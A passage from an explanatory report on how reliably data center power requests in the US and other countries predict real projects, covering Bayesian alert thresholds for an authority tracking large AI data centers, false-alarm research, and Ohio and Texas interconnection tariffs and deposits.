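Texas has a large effect on the national percentage. About 90% of the 474 GW requested there is for data centers, which would be roughly 40% of the national total if Wood Mackenzie counts requests as ERCOT does. Techstrong IT cites reports that about half the requests to PJM, the largest US grid operator, are credible, and that the share in Texas is far lower. Applying the national 28% to a request in either region would therefore be a mistake.

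Counts of announced projects give a smaller total than counts of power requests. Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW of proposed US data centers at the end of 2025, up by nearly 160% in a year. Its quarterly figures seem to have changed after publication. Techstrong IT reports that developers added about 25 GW in the last quarter of 2025. But Wood Mackenzie later said the 36 GW added in early 2026 was 19% less than in the previous quarter, which implies about 44 GW for that quarter. Wood Mackenzie may have learned of some projects late or changed its definition.

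Utilities publish their own estimates, usually without enough detail to check them. In July 2026, Exelon, which owns utilities in several eastern states, cut its data center queue by nearly 40%, to about 11 GW, and gave priority to the projects it considered more likely. It had already described 11 GW of data center demand as "high-probability" in 2025, and Atkinson advised treating such forecasts with caution. The cut removed about 7 GW from the queue but doesn't show that the remaining 11 GW will be built.

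*Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*, by Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg, says the utility AEP reported 30 GW of pending data center requests in Ohio in 2024, enough to more than triple its peak load. AEP later removed more than half of them after introducing stricter financial terms. Its sister company AEP Texas reports 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030, mostly for data centers, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. That is nearly half the record peak of the whole Texas grid. AEP notes that the timing depends on the availability of resources.

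Utilities have no common method for discounting requests. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, surveyed 25 large utilities in September 2024. Utility Dive reports that about 30% accepted the requested size and assumed demand would grow toward it over time. Another 30% reduced requests according to how advanced the project seemed, using evidence such as land purchases, permits and signed agreements. Ten utilities had data center requests equal to at least half their current peak load, but none expected data centers to exceed 35% of peak within five years. PJM has drafted a standard way to decide how much of its utilities' requested load to include in its forecast, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Proposes Changes to Large Load Forecasting*.

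### Who benefits from high and low figures

Investor-owned utilities profit from building, so they have a reason to favor high forecasts. In July 2026 the Houston utility CenterPoint said that 14 GW of its customers' projects were likely to be eligible for Batch Zero and that it expected load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). Some suspicion is justified, since a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study cited by Utility Dive found that most of 12 western utilities had overestimated future demand in the mid-2000s. But utilities also have a reason to forecast high out of caution, because customers and regulators will blame them if they can't supply a data center that does arrive.

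Developers as a group benefit when governments expect high demand and approve new lines and power plants. But a developer that already has land and a customer may want utilities to assume that rival projects are unlikely to be built, because that leaves more capacity for its own. This may be why the industry both warns against underestimating demand and complains about phantom data centers.

Existing customers could end up paying for equipment that nobody uses, so their representatives tend to welcome low estimates of how many requests will be built. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members are large power users, greeted the 28% estimate with "Well, imagine that" in *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026). Environmental groups have a similar interest when high forecasts are used to justify gas plants. Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026)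 argues that not even ERCOT believes the 367 GW forecast, and ERCOT has said the same. It recommends more energy saving and local solar power.

Consultancies sell forecasts to utilities, developers and investors, and often keep their methods private. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) does give the basis for its estimate. It compared utilities' five-year forecasts with market analysts' reports and concluded that the utilities had probably overstated data center demand by about 25 GW. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the analysts' reports.

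The parties disagree much more about the size of the discount than about the need for one. A high forecast would better protect ERCOT from blame, but ERCOT still rejected its own number as too high. This is better evidence for a discount than a low estimate from a group that opposes new spending.

### Other countries

Queues have also grown quickly outside the United States, and the rules governments have adopted in response strongly affect how many requests can succeed.

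In Great Britain, the queue for large demand connections grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to the energy regulator Ofgem. Data centers were a major cause. In early 2026 Ofgem asked for views on stricter entry requirements and larger financial commitments to discourage speculative projects. As in Texas, the queue has grown so quickly that the share already connected is a poor guide to what will happen to the newer requests.

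By June 2025, Alberta's grid operator had data center requests for more than 16 GW, well above the province's record peak demand of about 12 GW. It decided to connect no more than 1.2 GW of large loads through 2028 and to divide that amount among projects that were ready. So the grid could supply at most about 7% of the requested power in that period, even if every developer was serious. A low realization rate in Alberta would therefore partly reflect this limit.

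Ireland restricted new data centers around Dublin because the local grid was short of capacity. A policy that its regulator published in December 2025 requires new data centers to provide generation or storage to match the demand they request. Some developers had already looked to the gas network to power their sites. An authority that watched only electricity requests could have missed those projects.

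In the Netherlands, more than 10,000 large users were waiting for new or bigger connections by 2025. The regulator allows grid operators to give priority to some projects that serve the public interest, such as hospitals and housing. A data center without that priority could have land, money and a customer and still wait for years, so a long wait there is weak evidence that a request is speculative.

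Some governments choose which data centers are built or where. Singapore paused new data centers in 2019, then held a competition and provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four operators in 2023. China's central government approved ten data center clusters in 2022 as part of a plan to move computing toward regions with more energy. In such systems, an authority would learn more from the government's awards and planning approvals than from utilities' records of requests, because officials would have filtered most projects before they reached the utilities. The applications officials rejected might never become public.

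## What do unreliable requests do to an alarm?

Even if an authority knew exactly what share of requests would succeed, it wouldn't know which ones, so it would sometimes be wrong when deciding whether to raise an alert about a request. Three measures describe its record. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. The share caught is the proportion of real projects that produced an alert in time, and the rest are missed projects. Lead time is how long before energization the alert came.

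### Why fewer false alarms usually mean more missed projects

In this invented example, an authority receives 1,000 power requests, of which 100 are real, meaning they will lead to a data center at the requested place. Over time, applicants can show two pieces of evidence, such as a loan and an equipment order. Each piece exists for 90% of the real requests and 20% of the others. The authority can raise an alarm as soon as a developer files a request, or it can wait for the evidence.

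| When the authority alerts | Alerts | False alarms | Precision | Share caught | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At filing | 1,000 | 900 | 10% | 100% | 36 months |
| After the first piece of evidence | 270 | 180 | 33% | 90% | 24 months |
| After both pieces | 117 | 36 | 69% | 81% | 12 months |

Waiting for both pieces removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses 19 real projects and gives two years less warning. If the authority needed 18 months to arrange an inspection, every alert under the last rule would come too late, so the rule would miss all 100 projects despite having the best precision of the three.

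US tornado forecasters seem to have made a similar trade in 2012, after calls for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, studied 31 years of warnings and concluded that forecasters had begun to require more evidence before issuing one. False alarms became less common, but the share of tornadoes with an advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016. The average lead time also fell, from 18.8 minutes in the years up to 2011 to 15.6 minutes, partly because forecasters shortened the usual warning from 45 minutes to 30.

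Brooks and Correia found no sign that forecasters had become better or worse at telling tornadoes from harmless storms, only that they had changed how much evidence they required. Forecasters did get better at telling them apart in the early 1990s, most likely because of a new radar system. An authority could likewise reduce both kinds of error with better evidence, but if it only changes how much evidence it requires, it will usually reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

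### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The precision figures in the table come from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9.

new odds = old odds × (share of real requests with the evidence / share of other requests with it)

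In the example, the fraction in parentheses is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. The first piece of evidence raises the odds from 1/9 to 0.5, a 33% chance. The second raises them to 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25, a 69% chance.

Missing evidence also makes a request less likely to be real. Only 10% of real requests lack the first piece of evidence, compared with 80% of the others, so its absence multiplies the odds that a request is real by 0.1 / 0.8, or 1/8. The probability falls from 10% to about 1.4%. This calculation works only if a real project would normally have the evidence by then. A developer who filed last month may have no loan because it is too early to need one.

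The result also depends heavily on the starting chance. The same evidence would raise a request's chance from 2% to 8% in a very speculative queue, but from 28% to 64% in a better one. Authorities won't know the starting chance precisely, because the observed shares of requests that become data centers measure different things. Brooks and Correia had a similar problem, because harmless storms that forecasters correctly ignored are hard to count. They assumed that one in ten of the events forecasters considered was a tornado, and acknowledged that the figure was arbitrary.

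Multiplying by 4.5 a second time is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both among the real requests and among the rest. In each group, requests with one piece must be no more likely than those without it to have the other. Land and a building permit probably fail this test. A local government may refuse a permit to anyone who doesn't control the land, and a speculator who has bought land to resell has a good reason to get the permit too.

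If land is the first piece of evidence, the authority should assess the permit only among requests that already have land. Perhaps 95% of the real requests in that group go on to get a permit, and so do 60% of the others. The permit then multiplies the odds that a request is real by 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6, and raises the chance from 33% to 44%. An authority that treated land and the permit as independent would put the chance at 69%. If every applicant with land also had a permit, the permit would not change the chance.

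### One certain project in four possible places

When developers file duplicate requests, an alert about a single request is different from an alert about the data center itself. If a developer is certain to build one data center but files requests in four states, and is equally likely to choose any of them, each request has only a 25% chance of being real. An authority that alerts only when a request has at least a 50% chance would raise no alert and miss the data center. If it alerted at 20%, it would raise four alerts, three of them false.

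A single alert that lists all four places avoids both problems. If the project itself were uncertain, the chance for each place would be

chance that the project goes ahead × chance that it goes to that place

If a project has a 60% chance of being built and its developer is equally likely to choose any of four sites, each site has a 15% chance of hosting it. Some evidence, such as a contract with an end-use customer, may raise the project's chance of being built, and with it the chance for all four sites. Other evidence changes only how likely each site is to be chosen if the project is built. For example, the developer may have started work at one site. If it would do so at 90% of the sites it finally chooses but only 20% of those it rejects, that site's chance of being chosen, given that the project is built, rises from 25% to 60%. The chance for each of the other three falls to about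 13%, assuming the authority knows nothing further about them.

Hurricane forecasters often know that a storm is coming without knowing exactly where it will strike. According to *From Uncertainty to Warnings* (Berg, 2026), the US National Hurricane Center issues warnings 36 hours ahead, when its forecasts of a storm's path are off by an average of 35 to 40 nautical miles. It therefore warns a wider area than the one where it expects hurricane winds. When a storm moves parallel to the coast, a small error can mean that nobody in the warned area gets those winds. Berg still considers such a warning justified because the people there were at risk. The center also issues a less urgent alert, called a watch, about 48 hours ahead, when the path is even less certain.

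Counting duplicate requests as one project can give an electricity forecast the right total but direct an alert to the wrong place. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’* (2025), a briefing commissioned by Amazon's cloud business, describes how forecasters screened Australian requests. If three developers had each applied for power to offer the same prospective tenant a 200 MW site, the forecasters kept one request and dropped the other two, since the tenant would use only one site. But if the three sites were equally likely to be chosen, an authority that watched only the one the forecasters kept would be watching the wrong place two times out of three.

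### When is an alert worth raising?

How certain an authority should be before it alerts depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a request is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a missed project. If the authority alerts, its expected cost from error is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × M. Alerting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which is the same as

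p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed project cost the same, the authority should alert when the chance that the project is real is above 50%. If a false alarm costs $50,000 in staff time and travel and a missed project costs $950,000, it should alert when the chance is above 5%.

With these costs, ignoring all 1,000 requests in the earlier example would cost $95 million, and alerting on every one would cost $45 million. Waiting for the first piece of evidence would reduce the cost to $18.5 million, made up of $9 million for 180 false alarms and $9.5 million for ten missed projects. Waiting for both pieces would double the authority's precision but cost slightly more, about $19.9 million, not counting the lost year of warning.

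Earthquake warnings give a more realistic test. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated 10 million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage only when the shaking is very strong. They assumed a warning system that is given each earthquake's exact size and location but can't precisely predict how hard the ground will shake.

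| Alert when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

If damage would cost a user 100 times as much as protective action, alerting at a 50% chance of damage would save only 28% of the losses. Alerting at 5% would save 80%, even though 79% of the alerts would be false. In related work, Minson and colleagues also found that alerts for weaker shaking were more likely to arrive in time.

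The right threshold also depends on what people do when they get an alert. Minson and colleagues point out that getting under a desk costs almost nothing, while an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million. For data centers, the same 15% chance might justify a phone call to the developer, which takes little effort, but not an inspection in a rival country, which takes much more.

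### Why the costs are hard to state for AI

The formula needs only the ratio of the two costs, but even that is hard to estimate. As of 2018, Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated the costs of errors in tornado warnings, even though tornadoes have a long record of deaths and damage. Large AI data centers have no comparable record.

Most real data centers would do little harm if an authority overlooked them for a year, but a few might run a dangerous or prohibited project and cause enormous damage. If the authority set the average cost of a missed project at $1 billion and kept the false-alarm cost at $50,000, the threshold would fall to 0.005%. The authority would then alert on practically every request and have no way to choose which sites to inspect first. Missing a request may also only delay detection, since satellites could reveal the site during construction. The cost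 would then depend on how much the authority could have done with the extra time.

The harm from a false alarm is just as hard to estimate when governments distrust each other. An inspection can expose commercial or military secrets even if the inspectors find nothing wrong. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

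Daley expects similar disputes over AI and thinks better monitoring could make them worse. If better analysis of inspection data also reveals more secrets, a government may share less, and the other side will then be less certain and demand more access. Daley also argues that a government gets "information, not a warning" if it discovers a prohibited training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

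The formula is still useful when costs are uncertain. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, tested computer forecasts against past activity at five volcanoes. For Whakaari in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm would cost $500,000 and that one in five missed eruptions would cause a $20 million catastrophe. Acting on the forecasts would have reduced the total cost by about 36%. When they varied the assumed costs widely, the best threshold changed fairly little. They recommend starting with a threshold that does reasonably well under many cost assumptions and adjusting it as outcomes come in.

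An authority watching data centers could do the same, but it would learn much more slowly. Ardid and colleagues' forecasts looked 48 hours ahead, while the authority might not know until 2031 whether an alert about a data center planned for that year was right.

### What repeated false alarms do to the people who receive them

The formula also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. If people take alerts less seriously after several false ones, the tenth false alarm does more harm than the first because it makes them more likely to ignore a real warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and disagree about how strong it is.

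After a series of false sirens in the town of Carnation, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thought this was probably the wrong decision. In a study of tornadoes, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when the share of false warnings was one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies) higher.

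Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect deaths, so experiments are better evidence of cause. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which participants received advice on whether to salt roads against ice. Participants trusted the advice less and followed it less often when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The researchers called the effect moderate.

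In another experiment, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, asked people in the UK how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather in each of ten imaginary seasons. In the first nine, one group had a 47% chance of a false alarm each season, compared with 14% for a group that received accurate forecasts. The first group paid less for protection after a warning. But this effect was small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast, which both groups continued to take into account.

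Other studies found little or no cry-wolf effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual share of false tornado warnings in a county didn't predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took shelter. Residents also believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. Ardid and colleagues note that people still evacuate after tsunami warnings, even though the warnings are often false, and attribute this to good communication and trust in the institutions that issue the warnings.

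Other evidence comes from people who use a warning system as part of a task, which is closer to the position of an official reading alerts every week. In the experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched road scenes and heard warning sounds that were sometimes wrong. If the errors included false alarms, participants ignored the sounds even when the system was fairly reliable. Earlier driving studies had mixed results.

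On this evidence, false alarms probably reduce people's response to warnings, but the size of the effect depends on how the warnings are presented. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent, which can limit the loss of trust. If a data center is canceled, officials may lose less trust in a system that gave the site a 15% chance of getting one than in a system that said one was coming. None of these studies tested officials who receive reports about planned buildings. Officials have months to check an alert, which should help, but they may judge the system long before they can know how often it was right.

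An authority could allow for lost trust when it sets its alarm threshold. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) presents a model of flood warnings in which public trust rises after recent successes and falls after recent failures. In such a model, a very low threshold can cause so many false alarms that people have stopped listening by the time a flood comes. The same reasoning would justify a somewhat higher threshold for data centers than the simple cost formula gives, particularly for alerts that require other governments to act.

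### Dismissing the whole queue

The opposite mistake is to ignore every request because most are unreliable. In the earlier example, an official who predicted that none of the 1,000 requests would lead to a data center would be right 90% of the time but would miss all 100 real projects. The official would raise no false alarms, and the missed projects might not become visible for years. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge an early-warning system when most requests fail.

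Even a small share of a very large queue can be a lot of power. The Next Web's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* reports that requests across the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South exceed 700 GW, more than ten times estimates of what US data centers now use. If developers built a tenth of this capacity and used it fully, US data center demand would roughly double. In Texas, 1% of the 474 GW requested would be about 4.7 GW, which could run nearly 5 million H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate.

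Expected growth can be large even after most requests are discounted, as in Australia. Oxford Economics reports that screening reduced 44 GW of requests to 7.9 GW, and it expects new data centers eventually to draw only about 2.8 GW on average, which is still about six times the 0.45 GW that Australian data centers used in the year to mid-2025. The forecast may be too high or too low, but an authority that dismissed the queue because much of it was doubtful would have ignored most of the country's expected growth.

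Some utilities also report only requests that have passed a stricter test. PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania expects data centers to more than triple its peak demand by 2030, and the chief executive of its parent company told analysts that the projects "are real," according to Fortune (2025). A utility executive has a financial reason to say so, but PPL says that the projects in its forecast have contracts, often with financial commitments of tens of millions of dollars. An authority with access to those contracts could check this. A Pennsylvania lawmaker, Danilo Burgos, responded to the forecasts with a bill that would give state regulators more power to inspect how utilities make them.

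## Do fees and deposits remove speculative requests?

Fees and deposits can shrink a queue substantially. AEP Ohio, whose service area includes Columbus, had about 30 GW of data center requests before it began charging for studies and requiring long contracts. By February 2026, developers had signed contracts under the new terms for 5.6 GW. It is harder to tell how many of the requests that disappeared were speculative, because a high price can also drive away developers who would have built.

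### How a charge sorts applicants

A charge filters out speculative requests only if it costs speculators more, relative to what they hope to gain, than it costs applicants with real projects. A flat fee does this badly because everyone pays the same amount. It deters applicants who have almost no chance of building but has little effect on others. A payment that applicants lose only if they drop the project works better, because speculators expect to drop most of theirs.

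Utilities use four main kinds of charge:

| Charge | When the applicant pays | Who finds it most expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee | Before engineers study the request | Applicants with very little chance of building |
| Refundable security | Before the study or at signing, and gets it back later | Applicants who can't borrow cheaply |
| Forfeited payment | On withdrawing or missing a deadline | Applicants who are likely to withdraw |
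| Minimum bill | Every month, however little power the site uses | Applicants who asked for more than they need |

Suppose two developers each apply for 500 MW and post a $25 million deposit. One has a tenant and a 90% chance of building, while the other hopes to resell the land and has a 10% chance. If the utility always refunds the deposit, each developer pays only the cost of tying up the money, which is $1.25 million a year at 5% interest. If the utility keeps the deposit of any developer that drops out, the expected loss is $2.5 million for the first developer and $22.5 million for the second.

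The second developer may still apply if the possible gain is large enough. For the $250 million gain in Morris Betesh's example of a land sale, risking a $25 million deposit would make sense only when

p × $250 million > (1 − p) × $25 million

where p is the chance of success. That requires a chance of about 9%. The forfeited deposit would remove the long shots, but not speculators with the 20% success rate that Betesh described.

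### AEP Ohio's terms

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in March 2023 because it was short of transmission capacity. Before the pause ended, about 50 customers had asked for a total of 30 GW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, 2026). In July 2025 the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, approved special terms for data centers and told AEP to lift the pause. The commission adopted a settlement backed by AEP, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart over one backed by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a manufacturers' group (PUCO, 2025).

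AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centers of 25 MW or more. A developer must own, lease or hold an option on the land and give AEP a specific location and final size. The developer then pays between $10,000 and $100,000 for a study, depending on the size, and loses its place in the queue if it doesn't pay within 45 days.

After the study, the developer has 60 days to sign two agreements. One requires it to repay everything AEP spends on construction for the site if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months. The other is an electricity contract of up to 12 years, with up to four years for demand to rise and eight more at full demand.

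The contract also sets a minimum bill, which requires a large data center to pay for at least 85% of its contracted demand even if it uses less. The share is lower for smaller sites and reaches 85% at about 117 MW. A 500 MW data center that drew only 250 MW would pay for 425 MW once its contracted demand reached the full 500 MW. The minimum bill discourages oversized requests, which a deed or building permit would not reveal.

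Leaving is also expensive, because customers can end the contract early only after five years at full size and must then pay three years of minimum charges. When they sign, they must also provide collateral equal to half the minimum charges for the whole contract. AEP waives the collateral for companies with both strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the collateral.

Other terms make the rules harder to evade. AEP counts small facilities at one location together, so a developer can't avoid the tariff by splitting a campus into 24 MW pieces. A customer that needs less power than it contracted for may ask AEP to assign up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center. Both companies must attest that nobody profited from the transfer, a condition that removes one way of making money from power the customer never meant to use.

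### Where did the other 24 GW go?

New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the figures that AEP reported to the regulator on February 12, 2026:

| Stage | MW | Share of previous stage | Share of first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial interest | About 30,000 | | 100% |
| Developers paid for a study (36 sites) | 13,022.7 | 43% | 43% |
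| Developers signed contracts | 5,642 | 43% | 19% |

The starting figure is uncertain. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a presentation to the grid operator PJM, puts the Ohio queue at 38 GW. Of that total, 34% reached a paid study and 15% reached a contract.

The study fee probably didn't remove 17 GW by itself, because a developer planning a $1 billion building is unlikely to abandon it over $100,000. Developers also had to control the land and name a specific site at this stage, and many may have been unable to. AEP introduced these requirements together, so its totals don't separate their effects.

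Some of the missing projects may also be real. Developers had waited up to 28 months for AEP to lift its pause, long enough to find power in another state. Those who stayed faced another delay, since AEP told PJM in September 2025 that it expected the sites under study to begin drawing power gradually from 2031. A company that needed to open in 2028 could therefore have declined to sign even if it had land, money and a customer.

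The total can also fall without any project disappearing. If a developer first asked for 500 MW but signed for 300 MW to avoid a high minimum bill, AEP's total would fall by 200 MW even though the data center was still coming. This correction is useful to a grid planner, but not to an authority that wants to know only whether and where a data center is coming.

In central Ohio, developers signed for 49% of the power they had paid AEP to study, compared with 25% in the rest of AEP's territory. Perhaps the projects outside central Ohio were more speculative, or their developers had better alternatives. An investigator would have to trace the abandoned projects to find out, for example by checking whether the same companies later built in Indiana.

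It is also too early to know whether the projects that signed contracts under the tariff are real. AEP expects them to be in service by 2030. They make up less than a third of its contracted data center load. Developers had signed for another 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, so they did not have to meet its stricter terms for that load.

### The manufacturers' objection

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association agrees that the 30 GW was unrealistic but gives AEP no credit for reducing it. Its president, Ryan Ausberger, says in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* that AEP used the figure in the media but never as a planning forecast. In his view, the figure had never affected anyone's plans, and AEP's actual forecast stayed the same after the reduction.

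The association had already argued in early February 2026 that the smaller figure of 13 GW was still too high by at least 3.3 GW, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. AEP had multiplied the 13 GW by 85%, the share covered by the minimum bill, and put the resulting 11.1 GW in its forecast for PJM. The manufacturers objected that a developer who has only paid for a study doesn't yet owe a minimum bill.

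The manufacturers were right about this. AEP said in its presentation that new loads needed a signed agreement to enter the forecast, but it exempted the Ohio projects under study. Within days of the manufacturers' complaint, AEP reported signed contracts for 5,642 MW, about half the amount in its forecast, and said it would use the contracted total for transmission planning.

The manufacturers have an interest in low forecasts, because PJM buys generating capacity years ahead and its customers pay for it. They are also challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, where they argue that AEP shouldn't single out one industry and that it never gave the regulator solid evidence for the 30 GW.

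AEP replies that it has to serve everyone and can't plan its lines without accurate estimates from data centers. Zach Miller, who manages data center connections for the company, told Tomich that the tariff was meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers" and was working as intended. This answers the complaint about why AEP needed a tariff, but it doesn't show that the remaining projects will be built. Ausberger wants independent reviewers to check the forecasts, which would require AEP to show its contracts to someone outside the company.

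### Does the tariff drive real projects away?

The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, makes nearly the opposite complaint. In *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge*, Prabhakar argues that data centers can easily move and that AEP's terms will push them into other states or lead them to generate their own power. Existing customers would then pay for new lines without help from the data centers that were supposed to use them.

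Prabhakar points to Indiana, where another AEP subsidiary has a minimum charge of 80%, five percentage points below Ohio's, and where Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed settlements. That difference seems too small to explain a large migration, and the settlements suggest that major companies will accept terms almost as strict as Ohio's. Prabhakar identifies no project that left Ohio because of the tariff.

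The argument about private generation is more plausible. Prabhakar says that a developer can have a gas turbine running on its site in 12 to 18 months, compared with four or five years for a grid connection. He takes the grid figure from a report on power plants, so it may not apply to data centers. Electricity from the private turbine costs more, at $67 to $112 per megawatt-hour compared with $39 to $56 from a large gas plant. A company in a hurry might accept that cost, and avoiding a 12-year commitment to the utility would give it another reason to do so.

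AEP defends the tariff in general terms, saying it keeps electricity affordable for other customers. Jenifer French, who chairs the state regulator, said the terms would allow data centers to keep thriving in Ohio. Neither statement shows how many developers left.

Where they went matters a great deal for early warning. If a developer moved from Ohio to Indiana, it would probably file a new request there, and an authority with access to both utilities' records could find it. If the developer stayed in Ohio and built its own power plant without a grid connection, it might disappear from utility records. In that case, a charge that reduced false alarms would also have caused the authority to miss a project.

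### Texas proposed forfeitures, then dropped them

Texas law requires developers of large loads to provide financial security for each megawatt they request. In March 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission proposed detailed terms in draft rule 25.194, which Blumrosen (2026) summarizes in *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections*. The draft would have required a developer to post a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt before ERCOT studied its project. After the study, the developer would have owed a nonrefundable fee of the same amount, with the deposit counted toward it.

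Under the draft, if a developer withdrew or fell more than six months behind schedule, the utility would have taken what it was owed from the security, returned 20% of the rest, and kept 80% to reduce costs for other customers. A developer that had posted $25 million and owed $5 million would have got back $4 million and forfeited $16 million. A successful developer would have received a full refund of its remaining security only after the site had run at its contracted peak for five years.

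The commission adopted the rule on September 18, 2026, but in a much weaker form, as DiGangi reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) describes the main changes:

| Term | March 2026 draft | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee | $100,000 to $300,000, depending on size | $100,000 for every project |
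| Nonrefundable fee for capacity | $50,000 per MW | None |
| Grace period for missed deadlines | 6 months | 24 months |
| Security left after the developer's bills | Developer gets 20% | Developer gets all of it |

The grace period now runs from the project's overall energization schedule. When a project is 24 months behind, the utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT. The utility then has 60 days to deduct unpaid bills from the security and return the balance.

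This followed months of concessions. *Texas floats plan to ease data center approvals* (Webb, 2026) reports that the proposal the commission took up in March already had lower fees than earlier versions. The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, wanted the state's demands to fit the stages in which developers normally commit money. *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026) reports that the commission also reduced the nonrefundable fees for Batch Zero in June.

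Companies had asked for far smaller deposits. The power company NRG (2025) gave $10,000 per megawatt as an example of a reasonable refundable amount. Schaper Energy Consulting suggested $3,000, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Schaper's clients had more than 9 GW of projects in Texas, so they would have posted at least $450 million at $50,000 per megawatt, or $27 million at Schaper's rate.

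Early payments can also cause problems for real projects. The National Law Review's *The “But For” Dilemma* (2026) explains that companies seeking tax breaks or state grants usually have to show that they wouldn't build without them. A company that has already committed millions of dollars to a site may find this harder to argue. It could therefore file its power request later, which would give authorities less warning.

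The process the commission approved in June still requires developers to post security of $50,000 per megawatt for ERCOT's batch study, according to GridBeyond's *PUCT and FERC set out processes for data center connections*. But if the adopted refund rule applies to that deposit, a developer that drops out will lose only what it owes and the cost of tying up the money.

Texas might still make unused capacity expensive in another way. BTW Media describes a proposal to make developers start paying transmission charges when capacity becomes available, even if their data centers haven't opened. The charge would work somewhat like AEP's minimum bill, because a developer with no project would have to keep paying or give up its place.

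### How large is $50,000 per megawatt?

The Texas deposit is $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW site. At the Cloverleaf site that Vantage bought, developers plan a $15 billion complex with 1.3 GW of power, or about $11.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 500 MW site would cost roughly $5.8 billion to build, probably excluding most of the computer chips. The deposit would be about 0.4% of that cost, and the $100,000 study fee would be less than 0.002%.

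Complying with some technical rules costs much more than the deposit. In E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, an industry representative estimates that her members will spend between $500,000 and $1 million per megawatt, ten to twenty times the deposit, on equipment that keeps their sites connected during grid disturbances. She was arguing against the rule and had reason to stress its cost, but her estimate suggests that $50,000 per megawatt is a modest sum for a company that intends to build.

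The deposit is much more serious for a land broker who has paid only for an option on some farmland. The broker may need a wealthy partner to raise $25 million, and the partner will probably ask hard questions about the site before lending the money. The project then gets a second opinion from someone who could lose money on it. A letter from a bank offers less reassurance if the applicant has pledged other assets, because the bank can be repaid even if the data center never opens.

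### No national price for a request

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, has left these choices to the regions. Utility Dive reports that on June 18, 2026, FERC found most grid operators' rules for connecting large loads inadequate and ordered those operators to write their own. Arushi Sharma Frank, an energy consultant, said FERC had "punted" the decision but thought regional rules were unavoidable because grids differ physically.

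The value of a request as evidence will probably vary by region because the rules differ. An application backed by a 12-year contract in Ohio is much stronger evidence than one backed by a $100,000 fee in Texas. Regions with low charges may also attract speculators that other regions turn away. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) found that more utilities were adopting measures against speculation, but that changing state policies and utilities' own profit motives were hindering them.

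### What happened in the queue for power plants

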